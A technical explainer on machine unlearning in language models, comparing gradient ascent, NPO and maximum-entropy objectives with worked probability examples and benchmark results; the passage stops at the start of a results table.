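# Lowering an Answer's Probability versus Flattening the Output: How Unlearning Evaluations Tell a Removed Fact from a Hidden One

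## What does it mean for a language model to forget a fact?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model forget chosen parts of what it learned without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem back more than two decades, to work by Cauwenberghs and Poggio on support vector machines, a kind of classifier. Interest grew with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Whether that right extends to trained models is still debated. Generative AI added concerns about copyright and dangerous knowledge to the reasons for unlearning.

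A fact can't be deleted from a language model the way a row can be deleted from a database. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, and nobody can identify the particular weights that hold one person's year of birth. Developers therefore usually train the model a little further, with an objective that either raises the loss on the known answer or pushes the whole output toward equal probabilities. Explaining how these objectives differ, and what either could achieve, requires a few terms from probability.

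### Probabilities, loss and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a real number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained a model on randomly generated names and birth years, then asked it multiple-choice questions. One question was "When was Aidan Li born?", with the options 1961, 1958, 1965 (the correct answer) and 1994. Suppose that each year is a single token, that these four tokens are the whole vocabulary, and that the trained model gives 0.90 to 1965, 0.06 to 1961, 0.03 to 1958 and 0.01 to 1994 (these figures are invented). Logits of 4.50, 1.79, 1.10 and 0 produce this distribution,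 since their exponentials are about 90, 6, 3 and 1. The answer probability is the 0.90 given to 1965, which is one of four probabilities here and would be one of many thousands in a real model.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one:

$$\ell = -\log p_{\text{correct}}$$

With natural logarithms, the loss on 1965 starts at 0.105. It would rise to 1.386 if the probability of 1965 fell to 0.25, and to 4.605 if that probability fell to 0.01. The other three years affect the loss only through how much probability they leave for 1965.

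Entropy does depend on all of them. It measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The starting distribution has an entropy of 0.415. The maximum for four options is $\log 4$, or 1.386, and only the uniform distribution, with 0.25 on each year, reaches it. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that lowering the answer's probability does not guarantee a higher entropy, because the probability taken from one token may all go to another.

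The last quantity compares two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of $p$ from $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on their order. It is 0.971 when the starting distribution is $p$ and the uniform one is $q$, and 1.371 when they are swapped.

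### Three aims under one name

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for at least three aims.

The least demanding definition of forgetting is that the model should not state the fact, such as answering 1965 when asked for Aidan Li's year of birth. Whether that is enough for a deployed product is a separate dispute, but the fact can still show in other ways. If a model gives 1965 a probability of 0.001 and each of three other years 0.333, it would answer 1965 about once in a thousand times. Yet anyone who can see the probabilities can identify 1965 as the right answer because its probability is so much lower than the others. The output still depends on the fact, and any such dependence, including avoidance, counts as expressing the fact.

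A second aim is for the model to behave like a retrained model, one trained from the start without the examples to be forgotten (the forget set). *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the main objective of traditional machine unlearning. The retain set contains the examples on which the model's behaviour should not change.

The third aim concerns the weights. Deeb and Roger put it as a counterfactual: had the answer to the question been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. If the random generator had given Aidan Li the year 1958, the unlearned model should come out looking just the same, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. (Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.)

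A method can reach one of these aims and miss the others. If developers train a model to reply "I don't know" to every question about Aidan Li, it will never state the year. But a retrained model, which has not been trained to reply this way, would probably guess. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that blanket refusal drives scores based on overlap with the correct answer toward zero, while a retrained model may well score above zero.

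A retrained model can also state the fact someone wanted removed. If the retain set says that Aidan Li turned thirty in 1995, the retrained model could work out Li's birth year. Its weights would then carry the information, but this would not count as a failure under the second aim. The same can happen without such a line, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who removes every example containing a particular phone number, yet the model may still generate it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general.

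An odd case for the third aim is overwriting every weight with random numbers, which would destroy all information about Aidan Li along with the model's abilities. The resulting model would still pick 1965 about one time in four.

### The retrained model as a reference

Deeb and Roger report a result that bears on how a retrained model would answer the question about Aidan Li. They took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Their best run reached 31.2% accuracy, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Learning other people's birthdays evidently helps almost not at all, and picking the best run probably accounts for some of the small excess.

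A retrained model whose accuracy is near chance might still give 1961 a probability above 0.25 because of something it learned about names or about birth years in general. Retraining can also produce different models, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) notes that two models trained on the same retain set with different random seeds may give different probabilities to the forgotten answers. The standard definition therefore compares distributions over models.

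Yoon and colleagues set it out as follows. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R = D \setminus F$ the retain set. Write $\Theta_R$ for the random model that results from training on $R$, and $\Theta'$ for the model that results from training on $D$ and then unlearning $F$. Unlearning is exact if, for every $D$ and $F$,

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over the model's parameters, that is, its weights. It is approximate, with tolerance $\tau$, if

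$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

for some chosen measure of distance. One popular choice comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record in its data. It requires that for every set $S$ of possible outcomes

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Let $S$ be the models that give 1965 a probability above one half, and suppose 2% of retrained models do so. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the share among unlearned models must then lie between roughly 1.8% and 2.2%.

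If the forget set is the only source of the fact, exact unlearning in this sense also achieves the third aim. The retrained models were never trained on Aidan Li's year of birth, so their weights cannot depend on it, and the unlearned weights follow the same distribution. Definitions based only on behaviour are common, but they don't guarantee this, because two models can agree on every prompt that anyone tries and still differ internally. Yoon and colleagues allow the distance to be measured between outputs instead of parameters. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "exact" for a model that behaves identically to a retrained one. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding an output distribution as close as possible to the retrained model's.

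Exact unlearning is rare in practice. Some procedures achieve it without full retraining, but they require special arrangements during the original training, so they don't work on a model already trained in the usual way. Other procedures come with a proof that the result is close to that of retraining. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all of these are for supervised learning, such as training classifiers, and do not carry over readily to generative models.

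Some researchers also doubt that the retrained model is the right target. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls it impractical to assume that such a model is available for evaluation, and warns that imitating one may lead to made-up answers. Yoon and colleagues accept that retrained models make things up, but regard this as a separate matter because removing the influence of some data was never meant to guarantee accuracy. Where retraining takes too much compute, they recommend the best available proxy, such as the strongest checkpoint saved before the forget set was introduced. For Aidan Li, the reference model takes little compute to produce because the birthdays were added in a short final round of training, and only that round has to be rerun.

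### What the benchmarks contain

Three sets of test material come up again and again in this literature.

TOFU contains question-and-answer pairs written by GPT-4 about 200 fictitious authors, with 20 pairs for each author. Its forget sets cover 1, 5 or 10% of the authors. Maini and colleagues statistically compare the unlearned model with a reference model trained only on the remaining authors, called the retain set. They separately check that the unlearned model can still answer other questions.

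MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books as the text to forget. It scores six properties: word-for-word recall, recall of facts, signs that the text was in the training data, performance on the retain set, how well the method handles larger forget sets, and how well it handles repeated requests.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They count unlearning as successful if the model's accuracy on these questions falls while its general abilities stay intact.

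WMDP fits the first aim, since it doesn't use a retrained model, and TOFU fits the second. MUSE mixes the two. Yoon and colleagues observe that it uses a comparison with a retrained model to test for signs of the training data, but counts a lower score as better for recall. All three benchmarks evaluate the model's outputs, so none tests the third aim directly.

### "Suppression" and the terms used here

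A reader who goes to the papers will soon meet the word "suppression", usually in contrast to real forgetting. It has no settled meaning.

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what their designers intended. "Removal-intended" methods include gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set, and negative preference optimization (NPO), a related but gentler method. "Suppression-intended" methods are designed only to restrict the model's output, so the model may still encode the data. One example is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which disturbs the model's internal activations on forget-set text. Li and colleagues published it along with WMDP.

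Yoon and colleagues also sort methods by the primary aim of each line of work, but they put gradient ascent in the other group. They classify it and NPO as "output likelihood suppression", and they classify RMU, along with the objectives that raise entropy, as "internal representation obfuscation".

Bogen and colleagues define suppression as anything that targets a trained model's outputs, including an external filter, and removal as keeping the data out of training. The table applies these definitions to methods not all of which they discuss by name.

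| Method | Ren and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues | Bogen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, NPO | removal-intended | output likelihood suppression | suppression |
| Entropy-raising objectives | no class given | internal representation obfuscation | suppression |
| RMU | suppression-intended | internal representation obfuscation | suppression |
| Training the model to say "I don't know" | suppression-intended | behavioural refusal | suppression |
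| Blocking answer tokens during generation | suppression-intended | inference-time intervention | suppression |
| Retraining without the forget set | the ideal to approximate | exact machine unlearning | removal |

The labels are not stable even within a single paper. Ren and colleagues argue that gradient ascent works like suppression in practice, whatever its designers intended. They also classify as suppression a loss that lowers the probability of the correct token and raises that of its nearest rival, although this loss moves the answer's probability in the same direction as gradient ascent does. Yoon and colleagues say that WMDP measures "capability suppression", using "suppression" more loosely than in their own classification. The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* uses "behavioral suppression" for a result in which the behaviour has changed but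 the machinery behind it is still there.

This report uses separate terms for what a training objective does and what happens to the fact. A loss-raising objective, such as gradient ascent or NPO, lowers the answer's probability by increasing the loss on the known answer. A uniform-target objective pushes the next-token distribution on the forget set toward equal probability for every token. RMU is neither, because it sets no target for the output. A fact is hidden if the model does not output it under the test but someone can still recover it from the weights, and removed if the weights no longer carry information about it. "Suppression" appears below only where a source uses it, with that source's meaning.

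An objective's name doesn't tell us whether it removes a fact or hides it. Suppose that after unlearning, the model gives 1961 as Aidan Li's birth year, but a little further training on other people's birthdays brings back its original answer, 1965. Then the fact was only hidden, whichever objective was used.

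## What does raising the loss on the answer do to the output?

The simplest loss-raising objective is gradient ascent. Ordinary training calculates how the loss on a known answer would change with each weight, then moves the weights to lower it. Gradient ascent makes the same calculation but moves the weights the opposite way. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) describes the aim as roughly reversing the descent that taught the model the examples in the forget set. Ascent does lower the answer's probability, but because probabilities sum to one, other tokens must gain what the answer loses, and they gain it unevenly.

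### Where the lost probability goes

Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives, for a correct token $c$,

$$\ell = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative is $p_c - 1$ for the answer's own logit and $p_i$ for every other logit. A step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss is therefore

$$z_c \leftarrow z_c - \eta\,(1 - p_c), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq c)$$

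The answer's logit falls in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability. For Aidan Li, with $\eta = 1$, the logit of 1965 falls by 0.10, while those of 1961, 1958 and 1994 rise by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The new probabilities are 0.886, 0.069, 0.034 and 0.011. The year 1961 was twice as likely as 1958 before the step and is 2.06 times as likely after it. It therefore gets a larger share of the next step's logit increase, and its lead over 1958 keeps growing.

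Deleting 1965 and rescaling the rest would instead leave probabilities of 0.6 for 1961, 0.3 for 1958 and 0.1 for 1994, with an entropy of 0.898 (about 1.3 bits) against a maximum of 1.386 (2 bits). Even this distribution is some way from flat, because it keeps the model's old preferences among the wrong years, whereas gradient ascent sharpens them. In the limit of very small steps, $e^{-z_i}$ falls at the same rate for every wrong year. It starts at 1/6 for 1961, 1/3 for 1958 and 1 for 1994, so 1961's gets close to zero first, and its logit then grows without limit while the other two level off. The table shows the four probabilities along this path, assuming that the logits can move freely.

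| State of the model | 1965 | 1961 | 1958 | 1994 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.415 |
| Ascent, answer down to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.990 |
| Ascent, answer down to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.946 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.257 |
| 1965 deleted, rest rescaled | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.898 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The second and last rows give 1965 the same probability, and so the same loss, but their entropies differ. In the third row, the probability of 1965 is close to zero, yet the entropy is lower than before unlearning. This is because the model now gives 1961 a higher probability than it ever gave 1965. The probability of 1994 is also lower than it was at the start, although the training did not target it.

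*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how single training steps change a model's predictions, calls this the squeezing effect. In a simplified network where only the last layer learns, an ascent step on one example is guaranteed to lower the penalised token's probability and raise that of the most likely other token. The effect gets worse as the penalised token becomes less likely, as happens late in an unlearning run. The thesis also describes a toy model with a 16-token vocabulary, trained on random sequences. Ordinary training alone flattened its predictions, but adding an equal amount of ascent on other random sequences made them noticeably more peaked.

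### A loss with no ceiling

In ordinary training, the loss can't go below zero, and the gradient on the answer's logit shrinks as the model learns. Gradient ascent can raise the loss indefinitely, because each tenfold drop in the answer's probability adds another 2.3. The gradient also grows as the answer becomes less likely. Its size, $1 - p_c$, is 0.10 at the start, when the probability of 1965 is 0.90. It rises to 0.75 when that probability is down to 0.25, and to 0.99 when it is down to 0.01. The gradient is therefore almost ten times as large when the model has practically stopped answering 1965 as it was at the start.

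This matters more because all questions share the same weights. If the last layer computes logits from a vector of features $h$, an ascent step on Aidan Li's question changes the logits for any other question, with features $h'$, by the amounts above multiplied by $h \cdot h'$. A question about somebody else's year of birth will have similar features, so 1961 becomes more likely there too. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that ascent on the cross-entropy loss can drive logits to infinity and make the weights or gradients of a network's feedforward layers grow without bound.

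Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured the harm to other data as Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5% of TOFU. At each step, they compared the direction of the update with the direction that would raise the loss on other data. The harm followed the same course as the forgetting, was about as large or larger, and was worst between steps 20 and 40 of about 60. They attribute the harm to a factor of $1/p$ in the gradient, since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. In terms of the logits, this factor cancels the $p$ that would otherwise make the push on the answer fade as $p$ falls. They propose weighting each token by $p^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ set by the developer. If we hold the weight fixed during each update, the push becomes $p^\alpha(1-p)$, which for $\alpha = 1$ is about 0.01 once the answer's probability falls to 0.01.

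Without some such brake, the model breaks down, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to forget 1% of TOFU, the model came closest to the retrained one at the sixth gradient step and then moved rapidly away. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows what the output can look like after a collapse. They used gradient ascent on Llama 3.2 1B to forget 10% of TOFU, then asked it about the professions of a fictitious author's parents, a mechanic and a florist. The model repeated the word "always" over and over. The original answer's probability had dropped to 0.00, as the objective required.

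### Gradient difference and NPO

Gradient difference, one of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried on TOFU, adds a second term that trains the model in the ordinary way on the retain set. Writing $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, the objective to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

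The first term is gradient ascent on the forget set $F$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set $R$ counts. The second term resists damage to retained answers but can't balance the first indefinitely, because it can't fall below zero and the first has no lower bound. In Zhang and colleagues' test on 1% of TOFU, ascent peaked at the sixth step and then declined, with or without a retain term. *Stable Forgetting* reports that weights still grow excessively under gradient difference and identifies the ascent term as the main cause.

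NPO changes the forget term itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. NPO keeps only the rejected half, treating the answer to forget as the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

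Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the answer's probability goes to zero, so does this loss, which means there is a limit to what further forgetting can gain. The gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

The weight starts at 1. In the Aidan Li example, when the probability of 1965 has fallen from 0.90 to 0.01, the weight is 0.022 with $\beta = 1$ but still 0.78 with $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. The weight falls sooner for longer answers because $p_\theta$ is the product of all the token probabilities. If twenty tokens each fall from near certainty to one half, the weight is 0.4 even with $\beta = 0.1$.

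Zhang and colleagues proved how much this slows the divergence in a simple case, a two-class logistic regression whose forget examples are nearly orthogonal (they have almost nothing in common). The distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. In their TOFU experiments on Llama-2-7B, NPO with a retain term was the only method that kept most of the model's general abilities while forgetting 10% of the authors, as judged by TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model.

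But $W$ multiplies the whole gradient, so it changes the size of the step and not its direction. If we train on only one question, in small enough steps, NPO takes the model through the same distributions as gradient ascent. The ascent rows of the table would be the same for NPO, but the model would take longer to reach them, so NPO slows collapse but does not rule it out. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that a model can also reduce the ratio in the NPO loss by raising the logits of unrelated tokens, and that in practice it often outputs irrelevant tokens with extreme confidence. (The paper also says that the NPO loss grows without bound once the answer is very unlikely, but this is wrong, since the loss then tends to zero.) Its NPO model dropped from 58.5 to 43.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which is close to the 42.6 for gradient difference.

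A push that fades may also remove too little. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearned models with retrained ones by their margin, the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival. Unlike the loss, the margin distinguishes a model that is unsure from one that is confidently wrong. In the table above, the uniform distribution and the ascent row give the answer the same probability, but their margins are 0 and −0.89. The researchers measured the margin at the point in each answer where the model was least certain, for 14 methods, including NPO, on three sizes of Llama 3. In 41 of the 42 cases it was higher than the retrained model's, so the correct token was still too probable relative to its strongest rival. The exception was a gradient-difference model whose general abilities had collapsed. They attribute NPO's result to its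 push against the answer fading roughly as $p^\beta$ while the retain term keeps supporting wording that the forget and retain sets share.

### When the likeliest alternative is the same fact

In the birth-year example, every alternative to 1965 is wrong. But when the answer is a sentence, the most likely alternative may be another sentence with the same meaning. Li, Wang and colleagues give an example from TOFU. Asked which language the fictitious author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in, the original model answered that she writes her books in English to reach a global audience. NPO lowered the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, and the model then answered, "She mainly writes in English."

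NPO had penalised the word "English" only after the words that preceded it in the training answer. If the answer opens differently, that penalty may carry over only weakly. This answer appeared largely forgotten on common scores, which are based on the original wording.

To see whether the case was typical, Li, Wang and colleagues sampled many responses from the original model and sorted them into bands by probability. A second language model judged how close each was in meaning to the answer to be forgotten. The most probable fifth were the closest. Responses from the NPO model scored just below that band and much higher than a retrained model's. The researchers also tracked the bands during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most probable responses at first became even more probable. Gradient ascent later drove down the probability of every band, including this one, while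 NPO kept this band's probability high. These measurements are better evidence than the algebra alone, because the squeezing result concerns single tokens and doesn't show that the favoured sentence will be a paraphrase. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, lists squeezing into paraphrases as a significant failure of NPO-based methods.

Their remedy is to penalise the model's own favourite responses together with the known answer. The token version replaces the single correct token with a mixture $t$. A share $1-\lambda$ of it goes to the correct token and a share $\lambda$ to the model's current top $k$ tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. Minimising $\sum_i t_i \log p_i$ then gives the update

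$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\,(p_i - t_i)$$

For Aidan Li, take $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The top two years are 1965 and 1961, and the mixture gives 1961 a weight of 0.031. Its logit still rises, but by 0.029 instead of 0.06. That is slightly less than the 0.03 that 1958 gains, so 1961's lead over 1958 stops growing. In this simple setting, the method weakens the squeezing but doesn't reverse it unless $\lambda$ is larger than the total probability of the top $k$ tokens.

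The sequence version samples whole responses from the model and adds them to the forget set. This deals with paraphrases more directly, but it can only penalise the ones it samples and whatever resembles them. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiments, both versions steadily lowered the probability of the known answer and of its likely neighbours. The judge rated the outputs of both versions as more natural and less like the forgotten answers than those of the comparison methods.

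The benchmark gains were smaller. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained to forget 10% of TOFU, NPO scored 0.58 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, the token version 0.59 and the sequence version 0.61, compared with 0.64 for a retrained model. With the 8B model forgetting only 1%, the sequence version scored 0.49 and the retrained model 0.62. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 0.25, NPO and the sequence version did almost equally well, at 0.27 and 0.26. But the sequence version preserved more general knowledge, with MMLU accuracy falling from 0.58 to 0.54, compared with 0.44 under NPO. RMU had an MMLU accuracy of 0.55 and a biosecurity score of 0.29.

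### A model whose output did flatten

Researchers have also seen patterns other than squeezing. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning on a set of invented private details. Llama-2-7B started with several plausible candidates. After NPO, its former second choice had become its first, as the derivation predicts. After gradient ascent, the top five were random tokens. They call this a "probability seesaw", in which training pushes down the first choice and then whatever replaces it.

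Gemma-2-2B started with nearly all its probability on one token, and gradient ascent and NPO lowered that peak and left a more even spread over random tokens. This probably doesn't contradict the derivation. When the alternatives are all tiny and about equally likely, each gets about the same small push, so none becomes much more likely than the others for some time. We also can't infer much about the entropy of the whole distribution from five tokens out of a vocabulary of many thousands. But the starting distribution evidently matters, and the objective alone isn't enough to predict whether a given model will end up confident in a wrong answer or with its probability scattered over nonsense.

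The form of the retain term matters too. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the fluency of answers about the forgotten details from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B scored 4.90 before unlearning. After NPO, it scored 1.12 with ordinary training on the retain set and 4.65 with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model on that set. Their own method, ReLearn, trains the model on new, deliberately vague answers instead of using ascent.

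### When the forget set resembles the retain set

Even a perfectly controlled ascent may be heading the wrong way if the goal is to match a retrained model. Suppose someone picks the forget set at random from the training data. A retrained model has never seen those examples, so to that model they are just like test examples, and it should get about as many of them right. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, put a bound on the difference. For a forget set of size $|F|$, the retrained model's accuracy on it and on the test distribution satisfy

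$$\Pr\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{F}| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. If the retrained model gets 90% of test examples right, an unlearning method that drives accuracy on the forget set toward zero produces a model quite unlike the retrained one.

A one-dimensional version of one of their models shows how badly this can fail. Let a classifier have one weight $w$, and let every example, in either set, contribute the same loss $e^{-w}$, plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ that keeps $w$ small. Training on all the data minimises $e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$. Retraining without the forget set minimises the same expression, so unlearning should leave $w$ unchanged. With $\lambda = 0.1$, both give $w \approx 1.75$. But descent on the average retain loss combined with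 ascent on the average forget loss gives $e^{-w} - e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$. The data terms cancel, $w$ goes to zero, and the classifier loses everything it learned. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that even when the dependence between the sets is less extreme, the combined objective can lead away from the retrained solution from the first steps, in which case stopping early doesn't help. In another small example, it settles on a wrong decision boundary that later training on the retain set can't undo.

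The researchers also tested real networks, comparing 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones for each setting. Most runs of gradient ascent, with or without descent on the retain set, either changed little or broke the model. Some runs seemed to work when the forget set was just ten random images. But to get that result in practice, a developer would have to know the right learning rate and when to stop, which the researchers could identify only by looking at the retrained models. The combined method worked on one harder forget set without breaking the classifier, but it took about a quarter of the computation of retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

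These are image classifiers and small mathematical models, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues say that their proofs don't exclude better results from more complex models or methods. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single ascent step of the right size does unlearn successfully in linear models and small networks if the training examples are nearly orthogonal. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much the forget and retain sets overlap. They overlap a good deal in TOFU, where Yin and colleagues found that about 44% of the word pairs in the forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set. Deeb and Roger's birthdays are random, which brings them closer to the nearly orthogonal case, but the questions still share nearly all their wording.

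## What does pushing the output toward a uniform distribution do?

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of 1965 without specifying what the probabilities of the other years should be. A uniform-target objective gives each of the four years a target of 0.25. Training therefore lowers the probability of 1965, along with that of any wrong year that rises above 0.25, and the loss reaches its minimum when all four years are at 0.25.

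*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* proposes such an objective under the name maximum entropy. The argument starts from a randomly initialised model, one with no training at all. Such a model can't know anything about the forget set and can only guess, so the researchers take equal probabilities as their target. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ME}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,U)\right]$$

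where $P_t$ is the model's next-token distribution at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $U$ gives each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/K$. The average runs over the question as well as the answer, because performance on the retain set was less stable when the researchers left the question out. They add ordinary training on the retain set as a second term.

The name "maximum entropy" comes from a short calculation. At a single position,

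$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{1/K} = \sum_i p_i \log p_i + \log K \sum_i p_i = \log K - H(P)$$

The last step uses the fact that probabilities sum to one. Since $\log K$ is fixed, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the entropy. In the Aidan Li example, the loss starts at 0.971. For a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, it lies between zero and 10.37. Because the loss can't fall below zero, training can't lower it indefinitely, whereas it can with the gradient-ascent objective. This removes one cause of collapse.

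### Two directions, two gradients

Swapping $P$ and $U$ gives a different loss with the same minimum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \log p_i$$

Apart from the constant, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss averaged over the vocabulary, as if every token were the correct answer equally often. Training the model on a uniform target with cross-entropy therefore minimises $\mathrm{KL}(U\|P)$, which is not quite the same as maximising entropy.

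Both losses predate their use in unlearning. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, added small amounts of them to normal training to stop networks becoming overconfident. $\mathrm{KL}(U\|P)$ corresponds to label smoothing and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|U)$ to what they named a confidence penalty. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2020) also writes the two side by side in this form, and *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) derives the confidence penalty as a limiting case of a wider family. In Pereyra and colleagues' tests, the confidence penalty did better at language modelling and label smoothing did slightly better at translation. But the networks in those tests were also learning the correct answers, which limited the flattening, whereas in unlearning nothing on the forget set limits it.

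The two gradients with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(P\|U)}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(\log p_i + H), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(U\|P)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \frac{1}{K}$$

The table shows where one step of size 1 takes the four years under each objective, with the gradient-ascent step for comparison.

| After one step | 1965 | 1961 | 1958 | 1994 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
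| No change | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.415 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.886 | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.456 |
| Maximum entropy, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|U)$ | 0.858 | 0.087 | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.533 |
| Cross-entropy to uniform, $\mathrm{KL}(U\|P)$ | 0.793 | 0.122 | 0.063 | 0.021 | 0.698 |

Maximizing entropy at first resembles gradient ascent in that it pushes the most likely wrong year up the most. 1961 goes from twice as likely as 1958 to about 2.1 times as likely. Cross-entropy to a uniform target pushes the least likely year up the most, so the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.9. The resemblance between maximum entropy and ascent ends once the probability of 1961 exceeds $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the output's entropy, because the maximum-entropy gradient then changes sign and pushes 1961 down.

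The two losses differ more when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Suppose it gives 1965 a probability of 0.9997 and each other year 0.0001. The gradient on the logit of 1965 is then 0.75 for cross-entropy to uniform but only 0.0028 for maximum entropy, because both $\log p_i$ and $H$ are close to zero. Maximum entropy therefore starts slowest on the facts the model has learned most thoroughly.

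An example in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* fits this. After the first pass over the forget set, the model still repeated the answer to a question about an author's parents word for word. After the second, it produced a jumble of fragments in several scripts. The small gradient may not be the reason, though, because the learning rate was still rising during the first pass, and the AdamW optimiser scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, which partly makes up for small ones.

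### Maximum entropy on facts a model already knew

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* tests unlearning on real people that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already learned a lot about, which is more realistic than using TOFU's invented authors. The researchers chose 20 people to forget, wrote 20 questions about each, and built the forget set from the model's own answers. They also chose 40 neighbours who should be unaffected, using half in the retain term and half to measure the damage from unlearning.

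Model utility in this test is the harmonic mean of six scores on the held-out neighbours. Forget efficacy is one minus the average of five scores on the people to be forgotten. The table also includes the outside tests TriviaQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU. Each method has an ordinary retain term.

| Method | Model utility | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
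|---|---|---|---|---|---|
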